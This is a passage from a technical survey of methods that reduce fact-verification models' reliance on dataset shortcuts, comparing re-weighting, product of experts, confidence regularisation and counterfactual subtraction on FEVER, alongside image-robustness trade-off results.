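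A verifier that stops relying on FEVER's negation cue therefore probably loses little accuracy on real claims, though none of these experiments measured that directly. Even a cue that works on real claims is unsafe to rely on when people try to fool the verifier. If a verifier tends to reject claims containing "did not", someone spreading a false claim can word it without that phrase.

### Losses that come from the training method

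In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych compared several ways of training BERT to rely less on FEVER's cues. Two of them, product of experts and learned-mixin, use a bias-only model to find examples whose labels can be guessed from the claim's wording, and reduce those examples' influence on training. These methods lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.8% to 83.3% and 83.1%, respectively.

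The discounted examples may still be useful. A claim containing "did not" may come with evidence that plainly contradicts it, and a verifier could learn from that. Discounting many such examples is like training on a smaller dataset.

A third method, confidence regularisation, keeps these examples but trains the verifier to be less sure of its answers on them. Using the same bias-only model, it reached 86.4% on ordinary claims. On the first version of the symmetric test, it scored 60.5%, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training, 61.7% for product of experts and 60.4% for learned-mixin. This suggests that much of the accuracy the other two methods lost on ordinary claims was avoidable. However, the symmetric score is low enough that the verifier may have kept its ordinary accuracy partly by continuing to use the cues.

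Keeping the examples doesn't help as much when nearly all of them contain the shortcut. Utama and colleagues also trained models to recognise duplicate questions on Quora, where word overlap alone could solve almost 80% of the training examples. All three methods lost accuracy on the ordinary duplicates. Confidence regularisation lost the least, with accuracy falling from 88.4% to 85.0%.

Training a finished verifier on a small set of altered examples can also make it less accurate on ordinary claims, because it changes the same parameters that the verifier uses for those claims. If the new set contains few ordinary claims, little in the training penalises mistakes on them. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, even though the original examples are still correct and a single model might be able to learn both sets. Elastic weight consolidation tries to prevent this by discouraging changes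 to the parameters most important for the original task.

### Has the verifier lost understanding or only a shortcut?

Utama and colleagues question whether debiasing improves understanding or is "simply biasing models to other directions". Their test seems reasonable, because a model that has learned to reason better should still solve the clear cases it solved before, including those where a cue happens to point to the right answer. If it fails on them, it may have acquired a new bias.

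Their results on question pairs show how this can happen. In the PAWS test, both duplicates and non-duplicates share most of their words. An ordinary BERT labeled nearly every pair a duplicate, so it was right on 96.9% of the duplicates and 9.8% of the non-duplicates. Product of experts raised accuracy on non-duplicates to 49.9% but lowered accuracy on duplicates to 71.0%. The average of the two rates rose only from about 53% to 60%, so much of the 40-point gain on non-duplicates came from answering "not a duplicate" more often for both kinds of pair.

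But a verifier can fail this test for a good reason, such as switching from a cue to the evidence. In the invented example, this switch turns 17 correct verdicts out of 100 into errors and corrects 12 others. The verifier misreads the evidence on those 17 claims and was right before only because the cue pointed to the correct verdict. The lost accuracy reveals a weakness in reading evidence that the cue had hidden, and it does not suggest a new bias.

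One of the team's experiments seems relevant to this dispute, but its results are consistent with both sides. In a natural language inference model trained with product of experts, they found that most of the lost accuracy came from examples that training had given less weight. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored ordinary accuracy but also brought back the original failures on a test without the shortcut. Perhaps the lost accuracy had always depended on the shortcut. Or perhaps the main model could have learned to solve those examples properly but didn't because the bias-only model was already solving them during training.

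A direct check would be to take each claim that only the original verifier got right and pair it with a second piece of evidence that reverses the correct answer. If the original verifier gives the same answer for both pieces of evidence, it probably got the claim right without using the evidence. If it switches correctly, the debiased verifier has lost some useful ability to judge claims from evidence.

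### The theoretical argument from image recognition

Most of the theory comes from research on image classifiers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no amount of training data removes the conflict. Each input has a label $y$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

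When $p=0.95$, the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them is right more than 99% of the time if $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$, which is tiny when $d$ is large, can make the weak features look as if they came from the opposite label while hardly changing the strong feature.

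Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The strong and weak features point to different labels on 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak features are correct, and on 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is correct. To keep its error rate on ordinary data at 1%, the classifier can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of the inputs where the features disagree, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

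The invented claim example has the same structure because an opponent can change the signal that works best on ordinary data. The theorem shows that such problems can exist, but not whether real tasks resemble them.

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that standard image datasets don't force a trade-off between the two. After setting aside a few duplicate or very noisy images, they found that images with different labels were at least three times as far apart as the size of a typical attack. If differently labelled images are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can assign any image to the class of its nearest neighbour among all possible correctly labelled images. A change smaller than $r$ can't move an image closer to the wrong class, so this classifier is both accurate and robust. Real training sets contain only a sample of the possible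 images, so the proof doesn't provide a way to find such a classifier. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods.

Limited data may be part of the problem. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that even correctly labelled altered examples can make a model worse on ordinary inputs when data are scarce. Fitting the extra examples can distort what the model predicts elsewhere. Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary model labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and a second model then trains on both sets while an algorithm searches for damaging alterations. These are their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in percent:

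| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| On altered images | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with the same extra images | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The extra images improved the robust model's clean accuracy and robustness. They also helped the ordinary model, which remained 4.6 points ahead on clean accuracy. By contrast, training for robustness to rotated and shifted images raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

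Studies disagree about how more training data changes the effect of robust training on clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew, whereas Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training helped clean accuracy when examples were few and hurt it when they were plentiful. Both findings could be right, since a proof cited by Raghunathan and colleagues shows that, under weak attacks, the gap can first grow and then shrink as data increase. If an attack is strong enough to change the correct label, the gap can persist even with unlimited data.

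### What robustness costs image models in practice

The accuracy gap remains large in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image models trained for robustness with ordinary models. Some of the gap to the best ordinary model comes from that model's better design, so Bunzel also matched models by architecture. The last column below uses only the 90 exact matches, and the gaps are in percentage points.

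| Images and type of attack | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small change to every pixel | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, small change to every pixel | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, smaller change to every pixel | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

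Even the best robust model beat its matched ordinary model by only 0.4 points. These figures are still an imperfect measure of how much accuracy a model must lose to become robust, because the ordinary scores come from published results with varying training recipes and the newest robust models date from 2024. The gap has also narrowed. On ImageNet, mean clean accuracy among robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

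Some of the accuracy lost in robust training seems to bring no gain in robustness. When Wang, Ye and colleagues (*Robust Alignment*, 2026) weakened the training alterations only for images that were hard for the model to classify, clean accuracy improved and robustness barely changed. Compared with standard robust training, their full method, which adds another training objective, raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7% and its robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. Bunzel lists a clean accuracy of 93.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18, which is still about nine points higher.

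### Why the image results don't carry over to text

In these image experiments, attacks are usually limited by a number, such as the largest change allowed to any pixel. Researchers set the limit low enough that a picture of a cat still looks like a cat. Text has no equivalent limit. *destroR* (2025), which tests attacks on Bangla language models, points out that any edit to text is visible and that preserving the meaning takes linguistic care.

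Yang and colleagues' guarantee is hard to apply to claims when distance is counted in words. It covers changes up to half the distance between differently labelled inputs. "Peter Yates directed *Bullitt*" and "Peter Yates never directed *Bullitt*" differ by one word but need opposite verdicts, so the guarantee would cover only half a word and permit no edits. Yet "the man behind the camera on *Bullitt* was Peter Yates" changes most of the sentence and keeps the verdict. Word counts are also a poor measure of how far robustness extends. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that withstands a limited number of word substitutions can still fail on paraphrases.

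Measuring distance by meaning would avoid this problem, but a program would then have to determine whether two sentences make the same claim, which is close to the verifier's own task. A crude limit can also create a conflict between robustness and accuracy that isn't in the data. A verifier trained to keep its verdict after every one-word edit must get one of the two claims about Yates wrong, even though both could be ordinary claims.

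Part of the argument that the trade-off is avoidable does apply to text. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that if people can classify both the original and the altered inputs correctly, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. A careful reader can usually give the same correct verdict on a claim and a faithful paraphrase of it, so learning to handle paraphrases need not reduce clean accuracy. A particular training method may still reduce it, and we can't predict from the losses in *VanillaBench* whether it will do so for a verifier.

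## Can a changed training objective stop a verifier from relying on shortcuts?

Changing the training objective reduces a verifier's reliance on shortcuts, but no method tested so far eliminates it. BERT usually scores between 55% and 58% on FEVER's symmetric pairs after ordinary training on all three labels, and the new objectives add roughly 2.5 to 10 points. Their effect on ordinary accuracy ranges from a gain of about half a point to a loss of almost four points. The experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use models of about BERT's size, so they are too dated to describe today's language models.

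A training objective is a number that training is meant to make as small as possible. For verifiers, this is normally the average cross-entropy loss. The loss for one example is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label. It is 0.511 when that probability is 0.6 and 0.105 when it is 0.9. Every example counts equally, so a model can quickly lower the average by relying on a cue that works on most of them. The methods below change how much each example counts, change the answer the model is trained to give, or correct the verdict after training.

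### Re-weighting claims with give-away phrases

The MIT team behind *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* gave extra weight to claims that go against a cue, such as a claim that contains "did not" and is nevertheless true. Each training example $i$ gets a weight of $1+\alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is positive. For a phrase $w_j$ and a label $c$, the weighted share of the phrase's claims that carry the label is

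$$b_j^c=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[w_j\in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[w_j\in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)}.$$

Before training the verifier, a program looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_j \max_c b_j^c+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2.$$

The first part is small when no label dominates any phrase. The second part, scaled by $\lambda$, keeps the weights from growing too large. Training then proceeds as usual, except that each example's loss is multiplied by its weight.

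Suppose 100 training claims contain "did not" and 83 of them are labelled REFUTES. Reweighting lowers that share to a third only if each of the other 17 claims counts almost ten times as much as a REFUTES claim. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 100 claims are then equivalent to only about 36 equally weighted ones, so the verifier may learn less about both the cue and how to read evidence. The real calculation is more complicated because it has to balance all the phrases in a claim at once.

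As intended, the weights reduced the share of "did not" claims labelled REFUTES from 83% to 35%, and the share for "yet to" from 90% to 33%. But BERT's accuracy on the newly generated symmetric pairs rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM's accuracy on the symmetric pairs rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, and its ordinary accuracy fell by nearly five points. The verifiers may have relied on other cues instead.

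Re-weighting may reduce BERT's ordinary accuracy less than these figures suggest. Utama and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Mind the Trade-off* and averaged five runs. Re-weighting raised the symmetric score from 57.9% to 61.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### Product of experts

A list of phrases can't cover every cue in a claim. Product of experts replaces the list with a bias-only model, which for FEVER takes the claim as input without the evidence.

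1. The bias-only model gives each label $k$ a probability $p_B(k)$. The main verifier, which also reads the evidence, gives it $p_M(k)$.
2. The training program multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_C(k)=\frac{p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}{\sum_j p_B(j)\,p_M(j)}.$$

3. The program computes the loss $-\log p_C(y)$ from this combined prediction and uses it to update the main verifier.
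4. After training, the developers discard the bias-only model and use the main verifier alone.

Suppose an example has two possible labels. The main verifier gives the right one a probability of 0.6, and the bias-only model gives it 0.9. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.54 for the right label and 0.04 for the wrong one, so the combined probability of the right label is 0.54/0.58, or 0.931. The loss drops from 0.511 to 0.071, so this example now contributes little to training, even though the verifier alone still gives the right label a probability of only 0.6.

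The table shows how this changes what the verifier learns. The last column gives the size of the gradient on the verifier's raw score for the right label, which determines how strongly training raises that score.

| Bias-only probability for the right label | Combined probability | Loss | Push on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, no help from the cue | 0.600 | 0.511 | 0.400 |
| 0.9, cue points to the right label | 0.931 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
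| 0.1, cue points to the wrong label | 0.143 | 1.946 | 0.857 |

The verifier learns about a sixth as much as usual from the example where the cue points to the right label, and more than twice as much from the one where it points to the wrong label.

In principle, this training needn't harm the verifier's reading of the evidence. In the invented benchmark of the previous section, the cue was right 85% of the time and evidence reading 80%, with independent errors. Out of 100 claims, they agreed on 71 and were right on 68 of those, or 96%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 and rescaling gives the same 96%. The combined prediction is therefore as good as possible when the main verifier's output reflects only what it learned from the evidence, so training doesn't push it to learn the cue. Dropping the bias-only model would then lower benchmark accuracy from 85% to 80%, entirely because the cue is no longer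 used. Real errors are less independent, and a verifier with limited data can also suffer from the weaker training signal on easy examples.

An earlier approach tried to remove any information that a claim-only classifier could use from a model's internal representation. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* objects that the task may need the same information. The word "not" is a cue in FEVER, but a verifier that can't represent it will misread claims that contain it. Product of experts lets the verifier represent the word and only reduces how much relying on it lowers the training loss.

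Karimi Mahabadi's team trained the two models together and raised BERT's symmetric score from 56.49% to 66.25%. This 9.8-point gain is the largest for any of these objectives on FEVER. Ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 85.99% to 86.46%, but the 86.46% figure is uncertain. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) quote the same symmetric score for this model but an ordinary accuracy of 84.46%, which would be a loss of 1.5 points.

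Utama and colleagues got much weaker results with product of experts, which raised the score on the symmetric pairs by 3.8 points and lowered it on ordinary claims by 2.5. Their bias-only model was a simple classifier built on word vectors and trained beforehand, so part of the difference may come from how well it captured the cue. Random variation probably explains some of it too, since the symmetric score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across their five runs.

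### Debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi's team also tried a more direct way to discount easy examples. Debiased focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that depends on the bias-only model:

$$-\big(1-p_B(y)\big)^{\gamma}\,\log p_M(y).$$

They set $\gamma$ to 2 throughout and didn't tune it. If the bias-only model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.01 and the loss in the example above falls from 0.511 to 0.005. If that probability is 0.1, the factor is 0.81, so the example's loss is weighted 81 times as heavily.

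Setting $\gamma=2$ may be too strong. Suppose there are 100 claims with two labels, a cue is right on 85 of them, and the bias-only model always gives the cue's label a probability of 0.85. The 85 claims that follow the cue then have a total weight of about 1.9, while the 15 exceptions have a total weight of about 10.8. The cue is therefore wrong 85% of the time on the weighted data, and a verifier can lower its loss by learning to predict the opposite label. With $\gamma=1$, the two totals would be equal and the cue would not help predict the label. FEVER's third label changes these numbers, but $\gamma=2$ still overcorrects when the cue is strong.

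Debiased focal loss raised the score on the symmetric pairs by 7.5 points, to 64.02%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.99% to 83.07%. It did worse than product of experts on both tests, possibly because it overcorrected. The team also tested RUBi, a method from visual question answering that uses the bias-only model to mask some of the main model's output. RUBi barely changed either score, reaching 57.60% on the symmetric pairs and 86.23% on ordinary claims.

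### Confidence regularisation

Confidence regularisation, the method that Utama and colleagues proposed, has four steps.

1. A teacher, which is an ordinary BERT verifier, trains on FEVER and outputs a probability $t_j$ for each label $j$ of an example.
2. A claim-only model trains on the same data. The probability that it gives the correct label is the example's bias weight, $b$.
3. The method flattens the teacher's prediction according to that weight, which gives each label a new target $q_j$:

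$$q_j=t_j^{\,1-b}\Big/\sum_k t_k^{\,1-b}.$$

4. A student with the same design as the teacher trains to reproduce the flattened predictions, and this student is the finished verifier.

Suppose the teacher assigns the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the bias weight is 0.8. Raising each probability to the power 0.2 gives about 0.98, 0.55 and 0.55, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The right label still ranks first, so the student learns the answer but is trained to be less confident in it. With a bias weight of 0.1, the top label would keep a probability of 0.87.

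The student is trained on the teacher's predictions instead of the original labels, which could be a weakness. If a cue leads both the teacher and the claim-only model to the wrong label, the bias weight is low and the teacher's mistake is passed to the student almost unchanged, even though such an example should be among the most useful for unlearning the cue. However, the teacher may make few of these mistakes, because it was trained on the correct labels of the same examples.

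The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. Learned-mixin is a variant of product of experts in which the model learns when to use the bias-only prediction. The symmetric pairs came out in two versions, and their scores are not interchangeable.

| Training | Ordinary FEVER claims | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
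| Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| Re-weighting | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

The method in *Mind the Trade-off* raised ordinary accuracy on FEVER by 0.6 points, which is more than the variation between runs. It raised accuracy on the two versions of the symmetric pairs by only 2.6 and 1.8 points. The older, simpler re-weighting method did slightly better on both versions but lost 0.3 points of ordinary accuracy. The differences between the two methods on the symmetric pairs are within the variation between runs, so those results give little reason to prefer either one.

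The gain in ordinary accuracy may come from training a student to copy a teacher, which often improves accuracy by itself, rather than from debiasing. Utama and colleagues checked this on MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Ordinary BERT scored 84.3%, a student that copied the teacher without any flattening scored 84.6%, and the full method scored 84.3%, a loss of 0.3 points compared with the plain student. That loss was worthwhile because accuracy on HANS, a test in which shared words no longer reveal the answer, rose from 64.4% to 69.1%. If copying also helps on FEVER, flattening may have slightly reduced accuracy there without the table showing it.

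The method did lose ordinary accuracy on the Quora question pairs, which contain far more examples with a strong shortcut than MNLI does. The bias-only model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the Quora pairs, compared with 12% of the MNLI examples. The flattened targets were therefore nearly uniform for over half of the Quora data, and the student could learn very little from them.

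Confidence regularisation also makes the student's confidence a better guide to whether it is right. On MNLI, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.0 points to 5.4, while product of experts only reduced it to 7.7. This could matter to a fact-checking team that sends doubtful cases to a person, although the researchers didn't measure the gap on FEVER.

### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

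The methods above require someone to know that the claim's wording gives away the label. Sanh and colleagues tried to avoid this. They reasoned that a very small model can learn only simple patterns, so its confident mistakes should show where those patterns fail.

They trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, on the same claims and evidence as the main verifier. They then froze this weak learner and used it as the bias-only model in a product of experts. In a second version, they added some ordinary loss, which rewards the verifier for correct answers whether or not the weak learner already had them:

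$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{product}}+0.3\,\mathcal L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

Two shortcuts appeared in 1,000 MNLI training examples that the weak learner, a small model, got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted that one text followed from the other and the two shared many words. Researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand, so the model had rediscovered them.

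These are the results on FEVER, averaged over six runs, with the spread between runs:

| Model | Ordinary claims | Symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 85.61 ± 0.3 | 55.13 ± 1.5 |
| TinyBERT, the weak learner | 69.43 ± 0.2 | 43.10 ± 0.2 |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.97 ± 0.5 | 59.95 ± 3.3 |
| BERT, mixed loss | 85.29 ± 0.6 | 57.86 ± 1.4 |

The pure version gained 4.8 points on the symmetric pairs and lost 3.6 on ordinary claims. The mixed loss kept over half the gain and lost only 0.3 points on ordinary claims, which looks like a much better trade-off. The pure version's spread of 3.3 points is a practical problem because a developer who trains only one verifier could get almost all of the improvement or very little.

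The larger loss of ordinary accuracy makes sense because the weak learner reads the evidence as well as the claim, so some of its correct answers must come from simple but valid comparisons between the two. The training objective doesn't distinguish these comparisons from shortcuts, so it discourages the main verifier from learning either.

The size of the weak learner matters a great deal. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41.4 million parameters on MNLI, the main model reached 97% accuracy on the HANS examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, but only 3% on those that agree with it. Its accuracy on MNLI itself was 28%, which is worse than random guessing among three labels. The model had learned to predict the opposite of what the shortcut suggests. Testing it only on the examples that contradict the shortcut would have hidden this failure.

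### Subtracting the claim-only prediction

Developers can also train the verifier normally and remove the influence of the claim afterwards. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, did this with a method called CLEVER. They trained two separate BERT models with ordinary loss, one on claims with evidence and the other on claims alone. For each test claim, they subtracted the second model's output from the first's:

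$$O_u=O_{c,e}-O_c.$$

This approach counts only what the evidence adds to the answer the verifier would have given from the claim alone. The label with the highest remaining value is the verdict.

In one example, a false claim lists Idaho among the states that allow electrocution, where the evidence lists Virginia. The verifier gave SUPPORTS a probability of 0.89, so on its own it would have been wrong. The claim-only model gave SUPPORTS 0.98. Subtracting the claim-only model's probabilities from the verifier's leaves −0.09 for SUPPORTS and +0.09 for REFUTES, so the verdict becomes REFUTES, which is correct.

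With two labels, the subtraction changes the threshold for SUPPORTS from 0.5 to the probability the claim-only model gave it. This can correct the verdict when the verifier has used the evidence but given it too little weight. It can also reverse a correct verdict. If the claim-only model gives REFUTES 0.98 because the claim contains "did not", and the verifier correctly gives REFUTES 0.97 based on the evidence, the subtraction produces SUPPORTS.

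Xu and colleagues compared BERT-based methods on three tests. They left NOT ENOUGH INFO examples out of the training data, which may be why ordinary BERT scores much higher here than in the earlier experiments. Calibration, in the fourth row, adjusts the bias-only model's confidence to match how often it is right.

| Method | Symmetric pairs | Claim-only model fails | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
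| BERT, ordinary training | 72.08 | 78.05 | 61.93 |
| Re-weighting | 73.39 | 78.43 | 64.52 |
| Product of experts | 76.43 | 80.51 | 67.21 |
| Product of experts, calibrated | 78.55 | 82.31 | 66.98 |
| CLEVER | 84.73 | 90.17 | 68.34 |

CLEVER's improvement of 12.65 points on the symmetric pairs is larger than that of any other method in the table. But the middle test favours subtraction by design, because it contains only ordinary FEVER claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. If the same model is used for the subtraction, it always gives the right label a probability below 0.5, so subtracting its output can correct a wrong verdict but can't make a right one wrong. A program that always answered the opposite of that model, without reading any evidence, would score 100%.

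The symmetric test has a milder version of the same problem. Xu and colleagues used 717 of its 956 pairs, leaving out the 239 originals, so the original claims appear only with their labels reversed. If a cue gives the right answer for an original pair, predicting the opposite label is right on two of the three remaining pairs. CLEVER scored well above two thirds, so it must be using the evidence, but some of its lead could come from this imbalance. Any method that overcorrects, including debiased focal loss, could benefit in the same way on a test made up only of generated pairs.

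The rewritten claims come from Thorne and Vlachos's rule-based attacks and provide a fairer comparison. On them, CLEVER leads product of experts by only about one point, less than the spread between runs. But all four debiasing methods beat ordinary BERT by 2.6 to 6.4 points on these attacks, which they weren't designed for, and this is some evidence that removing a shortcut also helps against deliberate rewording. This benefit may not extend far, because most of the rewriting rules reverse a claim's meaning, often with a negation, and debiasing specifically reduces the model's reliance on negation.

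Xu and colleagues give no score for ordinary FEVER claims, so their results don't show how the subtraction affects accuracy on them. They concede that it can hurt performance when a claim contains no obvious cue, because it then removes useful information.

*Causal Walk* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) provides the missing comparison between BERT and CLEVER. On ordinary SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims, BERT scored 82.14% and CLEVER scored 78.68%, a loss of about 3.5 points. On rewritten claims, CLEVER scored 59.85%, less than one point above BERT's 59.08%. Zhang and colleagues gave the models several pieces of evidence at once and trained them for longer, so the tests aren't identical to the original ones, but the results suggest a considerably worse trade-off than the original results do.

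### Causal methods for several pieces of evidence

A claim-only model can't detect a shortcut in the evidence. PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims that need several pieces of evidence, has at least one such shortcut. A sentence saying that a post was flagged appears 85 times in the training data, usually with the label REFUTES. A verifier can learn to react to that sentence without connecting it to the claim or the other evidence.

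Causal methods attribute such patterns to a hidden common cause that influences both the text and the label, such as the habits of the people who wrote the dataset. They are designed to estimate $P(L\mid do(G))$, where $L$ is the label and $G$ is the claim with its evidence. The "do" means setting the text deliberately, which breaks its link with the hidden cause. CICR (Tian et al., 2022) combines such an estimate with a counterfactual step like CLEVER's.

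Causal Walk uses a technique called front-door adjustment. It can remove the effect of a hidden cause without measuring it, provided that the input affects the label only through some intermediate step that the hidden cause doesn't influence directly. Zhang and colleagues use a reasoning path $r$ through the evidence as this step:

$$P(L\mid do(G))=\sum_r P(r\mid G)\sum_{g}P(L\mid r,g)\,P(g).$$

The system approximates the formula in stages:

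1. BERT turns the claim and each evidence sentence into vectors, and a neural network links them into a graph.
2. Starting from the claim, the system estimates how likely it is to move from each sentence to each other one. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives $P(r\mid G)$.
3. It keeps the three most likely paths, and a second network reads the sentences along each of them in order.
4. For the inner sum, which covers every possible graph $g$, it substitutes a small dictionary with five typical graphs per label. It mixes an average of these into the prediction, so that the verdict depends less on peculiarities of the current input.

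The formula requires that the hidden cause, here annotators' habits, not influence the intermediate step, but it does. Every path starts with the claim, and BERT reads each evidence sentence together with the claim. If annotators' habits put "did not" into a claim, that phrase passes along the path to the part of the system that predicts the label. The theory therefore guarantees less than it appears to, and the method's value has to rest on the experiments.

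| Model | Ordinary FEVER claims | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.14 | 59.08 |
| CICR | 79.25 | 61.88 |
| CLEVER | 78.68 | 59.85 |
| CICR with a graph network | 87.38 | 59.21 |
| CLEVER with a graph network | 86.24 | 59.47 |
| Causal Walk without the causal step | 87.86 | 60.86 |
| Causal Walk | 90.19 | 62.13 |

Causal Walk beats BERT by eight points on ordinary claims and three on rewritten ones. Most of the gain comes from how it handles several pieces of evidence, since the version without the causal step already beats BERT by 5.7 points on ordinary claims. The causal step adds only 2.3 points on ordinary claims and 1.3 on rewritten ones, but it improves both, whereas CICR without a graph network gained 2.8 points on rewritten claims and lost 2.9 on ordinary ones.

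Zhang and colleagues tested Causal Walk on a symmetric version of PolitiHop that they built, rather than on FEVER's symmetric pairs. For each original claim, GPT-4 wrote a similar claim with the opposite label, along with its evidence. Causal Walk scored 57.02%, compared with 52.05% for CLEVER with a graph network and 51.17% for GEAR, a graph-based verifier without debiasing. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Causal Walk, the best of these methods, was therefore close to chance when similar claims needed opposite verdicts, even though it scored 80% on the ordinary PolitiHop test.

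### Verifiers built on language models

There is little evidence about how these objectives work on larger models. The results in this section come from BERT, ESIM and graph networks built on BERT. In a September 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues listed eight defences tested on symmetric pairs, all from 2019 to 2024, and called for language-model-based systems to be tested on altered claim-evidence pairs. The seven- and eight-billion-parameter verifiers that Leite and colleagues trained in 2026 would be obvious candidates for testing these objectives, since they could label more than 80% of FEVER claims without evidence.

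Recent work has moved towards changing what the model is asked to do. *Causal Prompting* (2024) adapts front-door adjustment to language models, using their written reasoning as the intermediate step, and includes fact verification among its tasks. For claims about tables, *CRAFT* (2026) prompts a model to write a contrary version of the statement and then a small program to verify each version. Both aim to make the model consider more than its first answer, but neither tests the training objectives above.

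Subtraction would be the easiest of the older methods to try, because a developer could prompt the same language model for a verdict with and without the evidence. However, BERT's verdict without evidence came mostly from the claim's wording, whereas a large model's may come from memorised facts. Subtracting the influence of those facts would help when they are out of date, but it would also remove one of the few safeguards against a planted article.

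## What does training on altered examples do to ordinary accuracy?

Developers can also keep the same training objective and add better examples. A verifier trained on altered and ordinary examples together usually loses less than one point of ordinary accuracy, and sometimes gains. One trained first on ordinary examples and then only on altered ones loses two to nine points. These figures come from experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly on models of BERT's size. The 2026 experiments described at the end of this section use larger or newer models but test different tasks.

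### Evidence from real edits to Wikipedia

VitaminC, the dataset of contrastive pairs, is large enough to train on. To build it, Schuster and colleagues collected about 200 million revisions of English Wikipedia articles. Many edits only fix grammar or formatting, so they used a BERT classifier to select 304,671 sentences whose edits seemed to change facts. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them.

For each confirmed edit, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another that the new sentence supports and the old one refutes. For example, one edit changed the reported total sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports a claim that sales were below 5 million, and the new one supports a claim that they were above 5 million. When an edit added or removed a fact without contradicting anything, one of the labels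 was NOT ENOUGH INFO.

This gave 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. In a sample of these claims, about half concerned numbers. About 15% of all the claims concerned COVID-19. To cover other subjects, annotators also edited the evidence for FEVER claims, which added 163,180 synthetic pairs. Three more people labelled 2,000 of the pairs. Agreement among the four labels was good but imperfect (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71), so some labels are debatable.

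The table shows accuracy in percent for two sizes of ALBERT. The last column instead shows the share of contrastive pairs on which the verdict changed. The attacks come from the FEVER 2.0 contest, and the verifier received gold evidence.

| Model and training data | Ordinary FEVER | Contest attacks | Symmetric pairs | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, FEVER | 95.07 | 62.01 | 81.18 | 55.53 |
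| Small, FEVER and MNLI | 95.62 | 63.97 | 85.67 | 61.90 |
| Small, VitaminC | 74.56 | 71.41 | 90.17 | 84.11 |
| Small, VitaminC and FEVER | 94.24 | 68.80 | 91.57 | 85.89 |
| Large, FEVER | 96.47 | 72.58 | 87.08 | 64.59 |
| Large, FEVER and MNLI | 96.81 | 69.97 | 89.75 | 70.44 |
| Large, VitaminC | 75.99 | 82.51 | 94.80 | 89.57 |
| Large, VitaminC and FEVER | 96.05 | 80.94 | 94.80 | 90.94 |

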